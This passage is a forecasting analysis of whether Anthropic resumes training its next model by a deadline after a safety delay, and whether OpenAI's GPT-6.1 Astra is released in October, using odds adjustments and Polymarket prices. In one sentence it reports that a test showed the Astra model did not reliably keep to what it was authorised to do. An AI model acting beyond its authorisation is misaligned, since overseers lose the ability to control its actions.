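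The next step is to multiply the odds by the numbers in the table, all of which are judgements. The number is above 1 for each reason to expect a start by the deadline and below 1 for each reason to expect a longer wait.

| Consideration | Reason | Odds multiplied by (judgement) | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated conditions | Anthropic will extend the delay if its safeguards fall short | 0.7 | 68% |
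| Cost | Each extra week postpones the next model's launch, and new chips arrive in December | 1.3 | 73% |
| Rivals | Google keeps releasing models, and OpenAI has resumed training | 1.2 | 77% |
| Public and staff pressure | Staff are worried, and a new incident would make a January start harder to defend | 0.8 | 72% |

Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026) reports that Amodei stated the condition openly. The company could therefore extend the delay without breaking a promise, so the condition deserves weight. However, Amodei has called the setbacks to its launches "costly delays", according to Scripps News. The forecast also allows for staff pressure, partly because Axios reported that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI fear their most advanced internal models are too powerful to release safely. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI and Anthropic staff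 fear top AI models are too dangerous* (2026) relayed the Axios report on 24 November. The adjustment for staff pressure is small because that fear is more relevant to releasing existing models than to training a new one.

The four adjustments nearly cancel out, so the forecast depends mostly on the starting estimate. Starting from 60% would give 57%, and starting from 85% would give 83%. About 70% is a fair forecast if readers treat it as a judgment rather than a measurement.

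Outsiders can't see the run begin, so the forecast also has to account for whether they will find out. OpenAI took 22 days to disclose that it had resumed training in October. If Anthropic started at the end of January and took as long, it would disclose the start around 22 February. Suppose the forecast question accepts a statement by Anthropic, or by an evaluator with access, published by the end of February. If a start in time has an 85% chance of becoming public by then, the probability of a confirmed start is about 61%.

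The 11-percentage-point gap between the two forecasts comes entirely from secrecy. If no confirmation had appeared by the end of February, there would still be a 28% chance that Anthropic had begun on time. Automatically resolving the question as No without confirmation could therefore mark a correct forecast as wrong.

### GPT-6.1 Astra on the day before

On 27 September 2026, an analyst could reasonably have forecast that the public would not get GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 5 September, Polymarket's *GPT Astra 6.1+ released by...?* (2026) showed a 29% chance of general release by 31 October and a 74% chance by the end of the year. Those prices were based on one dollar of trading, so they were little better than one person's guess.

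OpenAI had since disclosed that it was suspending training and internal use of its most capable models. A successor to Astra would almost certainly be among them, and staff could not easily finish testing a model they were not allowed to use. OpenAI had also delayed the first version of Astra in August over safety, which showed that it was willing to delay a release for that reason. These facts might have cut the chance of an October release from 29% to about 15%, though this estimate is a judgement.

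The public had learned of four safety delays in the 58 days up to 27 September. At that rate, there was about a 7% chance of hearing of another on any given day, from any developer. The chance of hearing the next day that OpenAI had shelved this particular model, instead of postponing it briefly, was perhaps 1% or 2%.

OpenAI knew from the test result that the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do, but the public didn't. The market was so thinly traded that a trader who knew this could have moved the price with a few dollars, though only by breaking OpenAI's rules.

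The Polymarket question counts any Astra model numbered 6.1 or higher, so it would not have shown whether GPT-6.1 was cancelled. If OpenAI released a GPT-6.2 Astra to the public before the end of December, the answer would be Yes, even though GPT-6.1 never came out.
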